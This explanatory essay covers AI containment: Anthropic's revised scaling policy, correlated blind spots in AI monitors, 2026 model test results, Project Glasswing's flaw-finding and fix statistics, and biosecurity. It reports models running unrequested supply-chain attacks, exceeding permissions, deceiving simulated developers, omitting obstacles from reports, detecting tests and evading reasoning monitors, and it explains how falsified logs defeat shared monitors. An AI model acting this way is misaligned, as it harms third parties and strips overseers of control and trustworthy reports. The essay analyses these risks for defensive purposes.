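Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks, used to commit the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the new policy, the company will adopt stronger safeguards than its current ones only if other companies do or if it has a "clear lead". Anthropic is therefore much more likely to pause to develop such safeguards when it is well ahead than when a competitor is close behind.

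The company's reason is that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Karnofsky led the work on the new version. The 2023 policy already allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe. In 2024, Anthropic widened this exception to cover a competitor that was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The new policy starts from weaker commitments and adds to them if the conditions are right, rather than starting from strong safeguards and allowing exceptions.

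Anthropic could still pause without a lead, since it clarified in April 2026 that it may pause in any circumstances it considers appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). But outsiders can no longer count on it to pause. Williams and Freund think the policy change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, though they already doubted that it would pause. On balance they still approve of the new policy, mainly because it requires more openness about risks and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep.

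The policy's condition of a clear lead is hard to meet in a close race. In April 2026, Anthropic would have lost its lead over OpenAI on AISI's attack simulation if it had paused for three months, though not its lead over open-weight models. If every leading company waited for a clear lead over all the others, at most one could have it at a time, and usually none would. They could still meet the policy's other condition by adopting stronger safeguards together, which would let them use part of their shared lead over other developers to improve safety without falling behind one another.

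One safeguard affected by the change, security strong enough to stop a state from stealing model weights, also protects the lead itself. Anthropic now recommends this security for the whole industry and no longer promises to provide it alone. A state that stole the best model's weights would immediately catch up with its developer. If that state were careless, the group lead would fall to zero, even if the state's own developers had been a year behind.

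## Whether the defenders' own AI can be trusted

A lead over careless developers helps careful ones only if their own AI works for them. That AI may itself be misaligned. It may be aligned but overreach, for example by breaking into another company's servers to delete a copy of the misaligned system because it thinks its users would approve. Or it may share a blind spot or an interest with the system it is supposed to stop.

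Overreach, misalignment and shared blind spots need different remedies. Tighter permissions help against overreach, because a system that tries to do what its users want will mostly respect a clear limit, but a capable misaligned system may look for a way around it. A shared blind spot can affect even a defender that stays within its authority, and running more copies of that defender doesn't remove it.

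### Why developers' systems might fail alike

Most organizations that want an advanced model will use a copy of somebody else's, because training one is so expensive. A company or government that insists on training its own has good reason to imitate a method that has already worked, since a failed run is very costly. Developers also use their current systems to help build the next ones, which can pass a flaw from one generation to the next. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study by Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues on automated researchers that try to mitigate alignment failures. Such researchers might catch flaws that people miss, but they might also overlook their own.

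*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) argues that today's models have overlapping training data, nearly identical designs and shared training recipes. Developers also use *distillation*, in which a model learns from the outputs of a larger one and may inherit its weaknesses. If a careless developer distilled a careful developer's model, the resulting system could therefore have the same weaknesses as the defenders' own. Ordinary robustness tests would not reveal this, because two models that each resist 90 percent of attacks get the same score whether they fail against the same attacks or different ones.

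Systems from different developers could also be misaligned for the same reason. In *Without specific countermeasures*, Ajeya Cotra imagines a model called Alex that understands how its developers train it. Human judges make systematic errors, so deceit sometimes earns Alex a higher reward than honesty. While humans are in control, its best way to maximize reward is to always look safe and to manipulate people when that earns more reward. If Cotra is right, every developer that trains a capable model mainly on human approval runs this risk, however careful it is in other respects.

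Shared causes matter because defenders need containment only when a careless developer's system is misaligned, which is more likely if alignment is hard for everyone. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the careless developer's system has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned and the defenders' system a 2 percent chance. If it is hard, the chances are 90 and 40 percent. Before anything is known about the careless developer's system, the defenders' system has a 21 percent chance of being misaligned. Once the careless developer's system proves to be misaligned, alignment is 90 percent likely to be hard, and the chance that the defenders' system is also misaligned rises to about 36 percent. Some alignment researchers expect something close to the extreme case, in which either all systems are aligned and containment is unnecessary, or none are and it is impossible.

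There is less reason to expect the defenders' AI to fail in the same way as the careless system if that system is misaligned because its developer skipped a step that the careful developers took. Systems with the same basic design can also differ in their *fine-tuning*, the further training that prepares a model for particular work. Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning would change the aims of a very general system or only direct it to a task.

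AI systems with the same design can also have different interests. Two copies of an aligned assistant working for rival firms will bargain against each other because each is trying to help its own user. Copies of a misaligned system that all pursue the same outcome in the world would not have this reason to oppose one another.

### Three guards with one blind spot

Like the three layers of defense described earlier, three AI guards that each miss 10 percent of threats will together miss only 0.1 percent if their misses are independent. But if they share a blind spot that covers 5 percent of threats, they all miss at least 5 percent, which is 50 times as many. In general, if n guards each miss a share m of threats, a blind spot covers a share b, and their other misses are independent, then

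P(all miss) = b + (1 − b) × ((m − b) / (1 − b))^n

The table gives the share of threats that every guard misses when each one misses 10 percent.

| Number of guards | No shared blind spot | Blind spot covers 1% | Blind spot covers 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | under 0.000001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Even these figures hold only if threats arrive at random. An attacker that knows about the blind spot can exploit it every time, and the guards will miss every attack. If the guards run on an open-weight model, the attacker can get a copy and look for the blind spot in private.

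Independence is hard to achieve even among people. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which the computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested programs that different people had written separately to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts. The problem is worse when a single AI model writes, defends and tests software. If the model tends to overlook a certain kind of flaw, it may write the flaw, miss it in review, and never test for it.

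Nagaraj and Lee derive a similar result for AI monitors that share a foundation model, the general model on which developers build more specialized systems. They call it the defensive monoculture. Suppose N monitors each estimate how suspicious an agent's behavior is, and defenders average the estimates. If each monitor's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation r, the variance of the averaged error is

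σ² × (r + (1 − r)/N)

Adding monitors shrinks only the second term. With a correlation of 0.3, ten monitors do about as well as 2.7 independent ones, and no number of monitors can do better than 3.3 independent ones. The 0.3 is only an example, since nobody has measured the correlation for the monitors that companies use.

This limit slows detection but doesn't make it impossible. Detection fails completely only when no monitor checks the relevant evidence. For example, if every monitor counts how many files an agent deletes and none records which files, the agent can delete vital ones at its usual rate without being detected. Defenders would then gain a great deal by adding a monitor that records file names, but nothing by adding another that counts deletions. Similarly, if five monitors read the same activity log, an agent that falsifies the log evades all five.

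Similarity between the guards and the loose system can help defenders find software flaws, as the flaw-finding model implied, but it hurts them in monitoring. The loose system may not have to look for the guards' blind spot, because the way it behaves may already seem normal to a guard with similar training.

Defenders could make their guards less alike by using different developers' models, different training data or different kinds of evidence. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* suggests that instructing AI systems to vary what they do might be enough to reduce shared failures. That would probably help against habits, such as always checking the same files first, but it would help less against a flaw that the model can't recognize even when looking at it.

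Diversity also has a drawback, because a single shared system can be stronger. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) points out that everyone who uses Google's spam filter benefits from its strength, which comes partly from its large amount of user data. One shared guard that misses 1 percent of threats is better than the three guards with a 5 percent blind spot, but worse than three that are truly independent.

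### What tests of leading models found in 2026

In December 2025, AISI reported that none of the models it had tested showed harmful spontaneous behavior (Computer Weekly, *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*). In July 2026, agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a single AISI test (Civil Service World, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). Most of those 10 runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the rest used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Models from competing companies failed in the same test, which is some evidence of a shared cause, although the test itself may have provoked the behavior in both.

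OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and called it "the most intelligent and aligned model in the world", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. OpenAI supported the claim with a simulation based on its staff's coding work, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. OpenAI also re-created the incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Without its usual safeguards, Astra never exceeded its permissions in that test, while Sol did so in 48 percent of cases, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*.

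AISI got the opposite ranking when it tested Astra before release. It placed the models in a simulated environment and recorded how often they carried out a *supply-chain attack*, tampering with software that other programs depend on. Nobody had asked for such an attack, and the targets were outside the scope of the task. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results, in which the older GPT-5.5 carried out no such attacks.

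| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags for serious misbehavior in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 | 34 |
| Exceeded its permissions in a re-created incident | 48% | 0% |
| Completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in a simulation | 6.3% | 29.2% |

AISI had switched off the filters that normally block this kind of activity, so the 29.2 percent rate does not apply to the product customers use. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have acted differently because it detected signs of a simulation, but AISI considers it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

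Astra often asked for permission first, which neither older model did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes took this as approval even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. This looks more like overreach than a hidden plan, but it isn't reassuring, because Astra also deceived simulated software developers during its attacks.

The tests most likely produced opposite rankings because they measured different things. OpenAI re-created an incident that it already knew about and had strong reasons to prevent from happening again. AISI considers past incidents valuable for testing, but says that finding failures no earlier model has shown remains an open technical problem. A defending system's work will put it in new situations, so its record on known failures is a limited guide to how it will behave.

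Rare failures also become numerous when a model does enough tasks. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 flags for Astra in OpenAI's simulation, which is about one per 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a million tasks would produce more than 600. Most would not be disasters, but the 34 included reading private messages with a credential the model had extracted and getting around a safeguard on live software. A perfect test score doesn't rule out such failures. If a model passes n independent trials without one, its developer can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing with that confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tasks would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, all representative of real use.

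Newer models are not always better aligned than older ones. In late September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also continued with tasks without asking the user and used outside tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

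The decision is evidence that a careful developer can detect a problem and give up a launch because of it. But Karnofsky hoped that honest reporting and acceptance of human control would be easier to get than full alignment, and a leading company did not get them reliably.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after resuming training with its models cut off from the internet (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). According to its safety report, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. In some tests, it was better at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent. Mowshowitz concludes that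 similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects the tests to become more misleading over time.

That conclusion may be too strong, but awareness of testing does weaken the evidence that matters most, which is a model's good behavior in tests. Bad behavior in a test still shows that the model is capable of it. Bengio and colleagues had already warned in February that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic's rating of the misalignment risk from Claude Opus 5.5 as "low" is open to the same doubt, and it is also a company's judgment of its own product. The evidence from 2026 therefore shows that leading models overreach, but it gives little indication of whether any of them has hidden long-term aims.

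Failures of this kind matter more as the models improve. In December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts the median cost for the newer model at $168. The safeguards were off, a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and no security staff were there to respond. The result does not show that the models could evade a capable security team. But a defender this skilled could do serious harm if it attacked the network it was protecting, and OpenAI treats unauthorized action by the model as one of two routes to severe damage, alongside misuse by people.

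### Whether reliability at narrow tasks is enough

A defending system may not need good aims in general if it does one job reliably. Finding software flaws is well suited to this approach because the model needs the program's code but no internet access, and engineers can check a reported flaw by reproducing it on an isolated machine. A false report wastes their time but does little other harm.

Omissions are harder to check, since a misaligned model could report nine flaws and omit the tenth. Comparing two models' reports can help estimate how many flaws are missing. Suppose one model finds 80 flaws, the other finds 60, and 48 are on both lists. The first model has then found 80 percent of the flaws the second found. If their searches are independent, the first has also found about 80 percent of all the flaws, so the program has about 100, of which the two models together have found 92.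 But if there are another 30 flaws that neither model can detect, the estimate is still 100 and the true number is 130. A model that reviews its own repair may likewise miss the mistake it has just made, so the reviewer should be a different model, preferably one with different training.

An AI that hunts a loose system has a narrow goal, but it may need extensive access to many organizations' computers and have to act quickly on incomplete information. People can confirm a software flaw by reproducing it, but they can't easily verify that no copies of a system remain. To be of any use, the hunter also has to persist when something blocks its way, and OpenAI found this hard to combine with respect for limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than earlier models to give up on difficult tasks but worse at staying within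 the limits that users set. If a hunter forces its way past a security barrier, it may be attacking an innocent company.

Defenders can divide the search for the loose system into smaller jobs. One AI system might only read activity logs and point out suspicious machines, while a person decides whether to switch them off. This limits the harm each defending system can do, but waiting for each human decision gives the loose system more time.

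Dividing the work doesn't solve the problem of a shared interest. If the loose system is a stolen copy of the defenders' own model, the model hunting it may have the same hidden aims and leave it alone. The defenders would do better to use another developer's model, if one of similar ability exists and did not learn from the same source. The short gaps between the leading companies make it more likely that a comparable model is available.

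## Hardening software before a careless system appears

Finding software flaws is one of the safer jobs to give an AI that nobody fully trusts, and Anthropic's Project Glasswing has tried it on a large scale. In April 2026, Anthropic considered its model Claude Mythos Preview better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws. It expected others to have similar models soon, including some who might not use them safely, so it gave the model first to organizations whose software much of the world depends on, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. This is close to what Karnofsky means by defensive deployment, so the results are good evidence of how much a head start can help defenders harden software.

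### What happens after an AI finds a flaw

Before users can install a fix, someone has to verify what the model found and report it to the program's *maintainers*, the people who look after its code. The maintainers then have to write and release the fix.

By May 22, Anthropic had used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and had found 23,019 candidate flaws. Claude rated 6,202 of these as serious (high or critical severity). Researchers, mostly at six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6 percent were real, but only 62.4 percent were both real and serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them.

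The table covers flaws of every severity unless otherwise noted. The November figures come from a public dashboard kept by Anthropic (2026). The May totals for reports and fixes come from the same dashboard, as quoted by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
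| Checked by people | 1,752 (serious only) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (serious only) | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Fix installed by users | unknown | unknown |

Most candidates never reach a maintainer. In November, the outside firms still had more than 31,000 left to review. Only 1,862 of the 6,009 confirmed findings had gone to maintainers after a review. Some of the rest were duplicates, but Anthropic says it also lacks the capacity to report everything it has confirmed. It had sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without an independent check, partly because some maintainers asked for them.

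Maintainers had fixed 12 percent of the reported flaws by November, but some reports were only days old, so the share eventually fixed will be higher. The 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by May 22 are a fairer test, because maintainers had more than five months to fix them. Even if all 629 fixes were for those flaws, which is unlikely, maintainers had fixed only 39 percent of them. This figure is rough because Anthropic later removed duplicates from its totals and probably misses some fixes. But it is below half, and in the flaw-finding model described earlier, better tools on both sides always help the attacker if defenders fix no more than half of the flaws they find. By November, the program had also been running for about as long as open-weight models take to catch up.

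Anthropic's partners separately found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in the first month. Anthropic did not say in its May update how many of these the partners had fixed. At first, partners could not share their findings outside the program, but Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had begun to let them share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public.

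### Why the counts of fixes differ

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts the number of fixes at only 217. That is 0.57 percent of the 37,966 candidates, although Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gave the share as less than 0.5 percent. VulnCheck took its number from Anthropic's ledger, which lists separately each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Anthropic's dashboard showed 629 fixes on the same day. VulnCheck's researcher Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, had found a similar mismatch in September, when the ledger showed 202 fixes and the dashboard showed 421.

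The ledger probably undercounts fixes. Garrity has traced 442 CVEs, which are public records of individual flaws, to Anthropic, and software projects usually publish a CVE once they have a fix. The trend also depends on the source, since fixes rose by 15 in the ledger and by 208 on the dashboard between September and November. However, the dashboard's higher number is Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't yet check most of it because the ledger doesn't name the affected program until the disclosure period ends.

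The percentage depends even more on what the fixes are compared with. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. Dividing the fixes by the candidates therefore mostly measures how slowly people check the candidates. As a share of the flaws Anthropic has reported, the fixes are 12 percent on the dashboard's count and 4 percent on the ledger's.

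VulnCheck also doubts that 94.2 percent of the reviewed findings are real, because the ledger lists more than 1,600 duplicates. Garrity thinks the duplicates suggest that other people are finding and fixing flaws before Anthropic reports them. But Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that matches another of its own findings, so these entries are weak evidence about outsiders. His better evidence is 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. He is also right that the 94.2 percent figure needs care, since it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix as confirmed findings.

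Claude also tends to overstate how serious the flaws are. In September, among the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious and the maintainers 51.3 percent.

In November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that sends maintainers findings no person has reviewed, reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg writes that curl's maintainers accepted five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, and three weren't bugs at all. The last was wrong too, and following its advice would have created the flaw it described. So 91 percent of the reports identified a real mistake in the code, but only 11 percent identified a security flaw. Scans of other programs may find more vulnerabilities, because curl's code has been heavily scrutinized and the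 project had recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability.

VulnCheck sells information about which flaws attackers are likely to use, so it benefits if customers believe that a long list of AI findings is not enough. Anthropic sells AI tools for finding flaws, so it has the opposite interest. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, had made a similar criticism in June in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026). He complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched, that there was "something fishy" about the data, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. He also denied, without giving evidence, that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models.

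The ledger partly addresses Schneier's complaint about trust. Each entry contains a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. Once Anthropic publishes the details of a finding, outsiders will be able to use the hash to confirm that Anthropic hasn't changed them since it published the entry. Until then, outsiders can't count the mistaken findings, because a hash doesn't reveal whether a finding is correct.

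### Who makes the repairs

Organizations that repair their own code have moved much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview found in its Firefox browser, mostly in a single release in April. According to HEAL Security, 180 were high severity. Businesses using Claude Security, a tool that scans a company's code and proposes repairs, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers fixed in seven months. The businesses did this with a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic says they were faster because they were repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers and a slower reporting process. The 2,100 figure comes from Anthropic and doesn't show how serious the flaws were.

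Even a well-funded team has to give up other work to move this fast. The Firefox team spends 27 percent of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10 percent a year earlier (何, 2026, *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*). A volunteer with a full-time job elsewhere has no staff to reassign. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the team behind OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, now gets about 70 security messages a month, up from about nine. curl's maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July to recover (Stenberg, 2026, *What the bliss taught us*).

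Anthropic agrees that the bottleneck is people's capacity to check, report and repair flaws, and says some maintainers have asked it to slow down. In May, it also attributed the low number of fixes to most of its reports being recent and to some maintainers repairing flaws without announcing it. The first reason has weakened since then. Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw covers only flaws already patched, so it does not show that the backlog will clear quickly.

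AI can both find flaws and write repairs, but someone still has to judge the repairs. Some of the patches that OSS Scanner proposed for curl were almost exactly right, though more often a person had to work out the repair. Maintainers have good reason to read each patch carefully, because GPT-6 Astra tampered with simulated software that others depended on in AISI's tests. A project that accepted AI-written changes unread would be easy for a misaligned system to compromise. Phil Estes, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, told IT Brew's Higgins that working with existing projects is the tricky step, because open source has always depended on trust.

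A released fix protects only the people who install it. Stenberg describes a meeting with a large American power infrastructure company that had found an old copy of curl's code, with several publicly known flaws, in a Windows system folder. The company asked curl's developers to update it. They couldn't, because another program had installed that copy, and only that program's developer could replace it safely. A loose system trying to get into the company could use those flaws as easily as undiscovered ones.

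### Other programs

Glasswing's initial funding helped people find flaws much more than it helped maintainers fix them. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model credits and donated $4 million to open-source organizations. In August, it added $35 million in credits for open-source security work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Credits can pay for AI-written patches but not for the time maintainers spend reviewing them.

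OpenAI has a similar program called Daybreak. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI told Mozilla about the flaws its model had found and suggested fixes. Mozilla still had to test and release the fixes.

The US government's Gold Eagle program, which began in July, aims to speed up the later stages. It is supposed to create a clearinghouse that takes in reports of flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure and gets them patched. Several industry coalitions have related aims:

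- Lightwell, from IBM and Red Hat, has a $5 billion investment and 20,000 engineers. It can repair the exact version of a program that a customer is running, which makes the repair easier to install. So far, this service is open only to founding partners.
- Athena, led by the security company Chainguard, pools the flaws its members find and gives them private, repaired versions of programs before the flaws become public. It had processed more than 40,000 flaws by early July, but processing a flaw is not the same as fixing it.
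- Akrites, from the Linux Foundation, plans a shared team to help open-source projects respond to reports. Anthropic and OpenAI are both partners.

Lightwell and Athena protect their members first, and many members are large banks. That order may make sense if an attack on a bank would do the most damage. But an escaped AI system that needs computers to run on could take over those of organizations that belong to no coalition.

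Automated patching contests have tested how much software repair machines can do. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its first, the Cyber Grand Challenge, a decade ago. In its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in 2025, the finalists' systems repaired most of the planted flaws they found. The contestants did not have to persuade busy maintainers to accept the repairs or users, such as hospitals, to install them.

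### Whether today's fixes would stop a stronger system

Fixing the flaws that AI finds today helps most against a misaligned system of similar ability. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said in May that the project's private security mailing list had become almost unmanageable because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. A misaligned system about as capable as those tools would probably find many of these flaws too.

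A much stronger system would also find flaws that today's tools miss. Mythos Preview's early discoveries included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

Firefox's recent history is similar. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws as it had with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier. Mozilla concluded that "the zero-days are numbered", PC Gamer reported. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has since found another 81. And in Epoch AI's test of the open-weight model GLM-5.3, one of the flaws the model used against Firefox was previously unknown, Thomas reports in *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*. Programmers may have introduced some of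 these flaws after April, so Mythos Preview didn't necessarily miss them all. But months of searching with some of the best available models had not made Firefox safe from GLM-5.3, which is well behind them.

Defenders can also protect a program without finding its flaws, by cutting off code that outsiders don't need to reach. Anthropic used Claude to look for such code in 25 open-source projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) reports 493 issues. In 94 cases, a combination of settings silently switched off a security control. One of these had existed for 21 years.

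In OpenSSH, which people use to log in to computers remotely, Claude found about 4,500 lines of experimental code that a stranger could reach without logging in, even if the administrator had disabled the feature. The first repair left two gaps. After the second, a stranger could reach about a fifth less OpenSSH code than before. Any flaw in the blocked code is now much harder to exploit, however good the attacker is at finding flaws. But the other four-fifths is still exposed, and a stronger system needs only one usable flaw there. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* reports that Anthropic now recommends this approach over hunting for individual flaws, which the company says scales poorly and can never guarantee security.

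Rewriting a program in a language such as Rust prevents many memory errors. Stenberg estimates that this would have prevented 14 of the 81 vulnerabilities confirmed in curl in 2026, or 17 percent. The benefit could be larger for a browser. Tamindir's *Firefox 159'da 167 Açık Kapandı, 41'ini OpenAI Bildirdi* reports that 97 of the 167 flaws fixed in Firefox 159, or 58 percent, involved the program using memory it had already released, a mistake that Rust normally prevents.

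AI has made such rewrites cheap. Somebody recently used AI agents to convert curl to Rust for a reported $8,600. But curl's own developers fixed about 200 bugs during the roughly three weeks this took, and the copy has none of those fixes. Whoever maintains a rewrite has to keep carrying over fixes from the original or find and fix the same problems separately.

Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. If the proof is sound, no attacker can find a flaw of the kind it rules out. But the specification may leave out something that matters, such as a fault in the hardware, and developers may have to redo part of the proof whenever they change the code. Formal verification is therefore more practical for a small program that rarely changes than for a browser with a new release every few weeks.

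### Whether finding flaws arms attackers

Finding a flaw can help attackers if they learn about it before users have installed a fix. As of November, Anthropic had told maintainers about nearly 4,500 flaws that had no known fix. The public ledger omits the details of unpublished flaws, but Anthropic, the outside firms and the maintainers each hold some of those details. Coalitions such as Athena also pool findings from many members. Anyone who broke into one of these collections, whether a careless developer's system or a state, would get a list of ways into other computers.

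So far, VulnCheck knows of attacks using only two of the 442 flaws it attributes to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But we would also expect few attacks if defenders had found and fixed the flaws first, and VulnCheck can't count attacks that nobody noticed.

For serious software flaws that it reports from January 2027 onward, Anthropic will cut the time before publication from 90 days to 30, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). The company says other models are increasingly likely to find a flaw that one model has found, so it no longer expects flaws to stay secret for months. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* allows 14 more days if the maintainers are making progress, and lets the company adjust the deadline if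 a repair is unusually complex.

At the rate maintainers have been fixing flaws, many will probably still have no fix when the 30 days are up. Publishing an unfixed flaw helps defenders who can block the attack in some other way, but it also shows attackers where to look. Secrecy offers little protection against a misaligned system that could find the flaw itself, so the shorter deadline adds little risk from such a system. It adds more risk from ordinary criminals who don't have such a capable model.

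Releasing a fix can also reveal the flaw it repairs. GLM-5.3 needed only 12 to 48 hours to build its attacks on Firefox, according to astera.ru's *ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась находить и использовать уязвимости Firefox*. In response, Mozilla has released new versions more often since September, according to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*. It also keeps some tests private until the fix has reached users, because a test can show how to trigger the flaw.

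Mozilla now also plans to stagger certain fixes. An attacker may need one flaw to take over the part of Firefox that displays a web page and another to escape into the rest of the computer. If Mozilla publishes the two fixes at different times, an attacker who works out the first flaw will have fewer clues to the second. This works for a browser that usually updates itself within days, but it would not protect the power company's forgotten copy of curl.

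## Hardening the world against engineered disease

Engineered disease is the standard hard case for containment because it spreads by itself and people can't be patched like software. Most defenses are also physical goods, such as masks, air filters and vaccines, which people have to make, deliver and pay for.

Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. The study, *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, published in 2025 by RAND's Casey Aveggio and three colleagues, describes broad asymmetries between attackers and defenders. These can support a judgment about which side is better off, but without a cost ratio they can't show how large a majority of resources the defenders would need. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also sees an asymmetry. In a passage quoted in *You don't understand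 the offense defense balance pt 1*, he adds that future technology might conceivably shift the balance toward defense. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* recommends pursuing that shift through differential technology development, which means steering innovation so that defenses advance faster than the means of attack.

### A trial with laboratory novices

Deliberately causing an outbreak requires practical laboratory work, and AI might make that work easier. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on the question. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. The virus they used is not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or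 the internet and leading AI models, with the models' safety classifiers turned off.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), so AI made no detectable difference on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. But people with AI got further through most of the intermediate steps. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6.

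The trial could easily have missed a real effect, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect. Part of the difficulty was probably a lack of hands-on skill, since both groups found YouTube more helpful than any AI model. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* reports that RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models also frequently gave incorrect advice.

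Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case, and it is even less informative about a capable system acting on its own. They tested how much mid-2025 models helped unskilled people who asked them questions. A much more capable system would not depend on a novice to ask the right question or notice a wrong answer, and it might hire or deceive people who already had the skills. It would still have to set up a laboratory and obtain the materials, which the trial did not test.

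### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories commonly order synthetic DNA from specialized companies. Companies that screen orders compare each one with databases of known pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and investigate anything suspicious before deciding whether to fill the order. Ordering DNA is one of the few steps at which a misaligned system trying to engineer a disease would need the cooperation of a business that can refuse.

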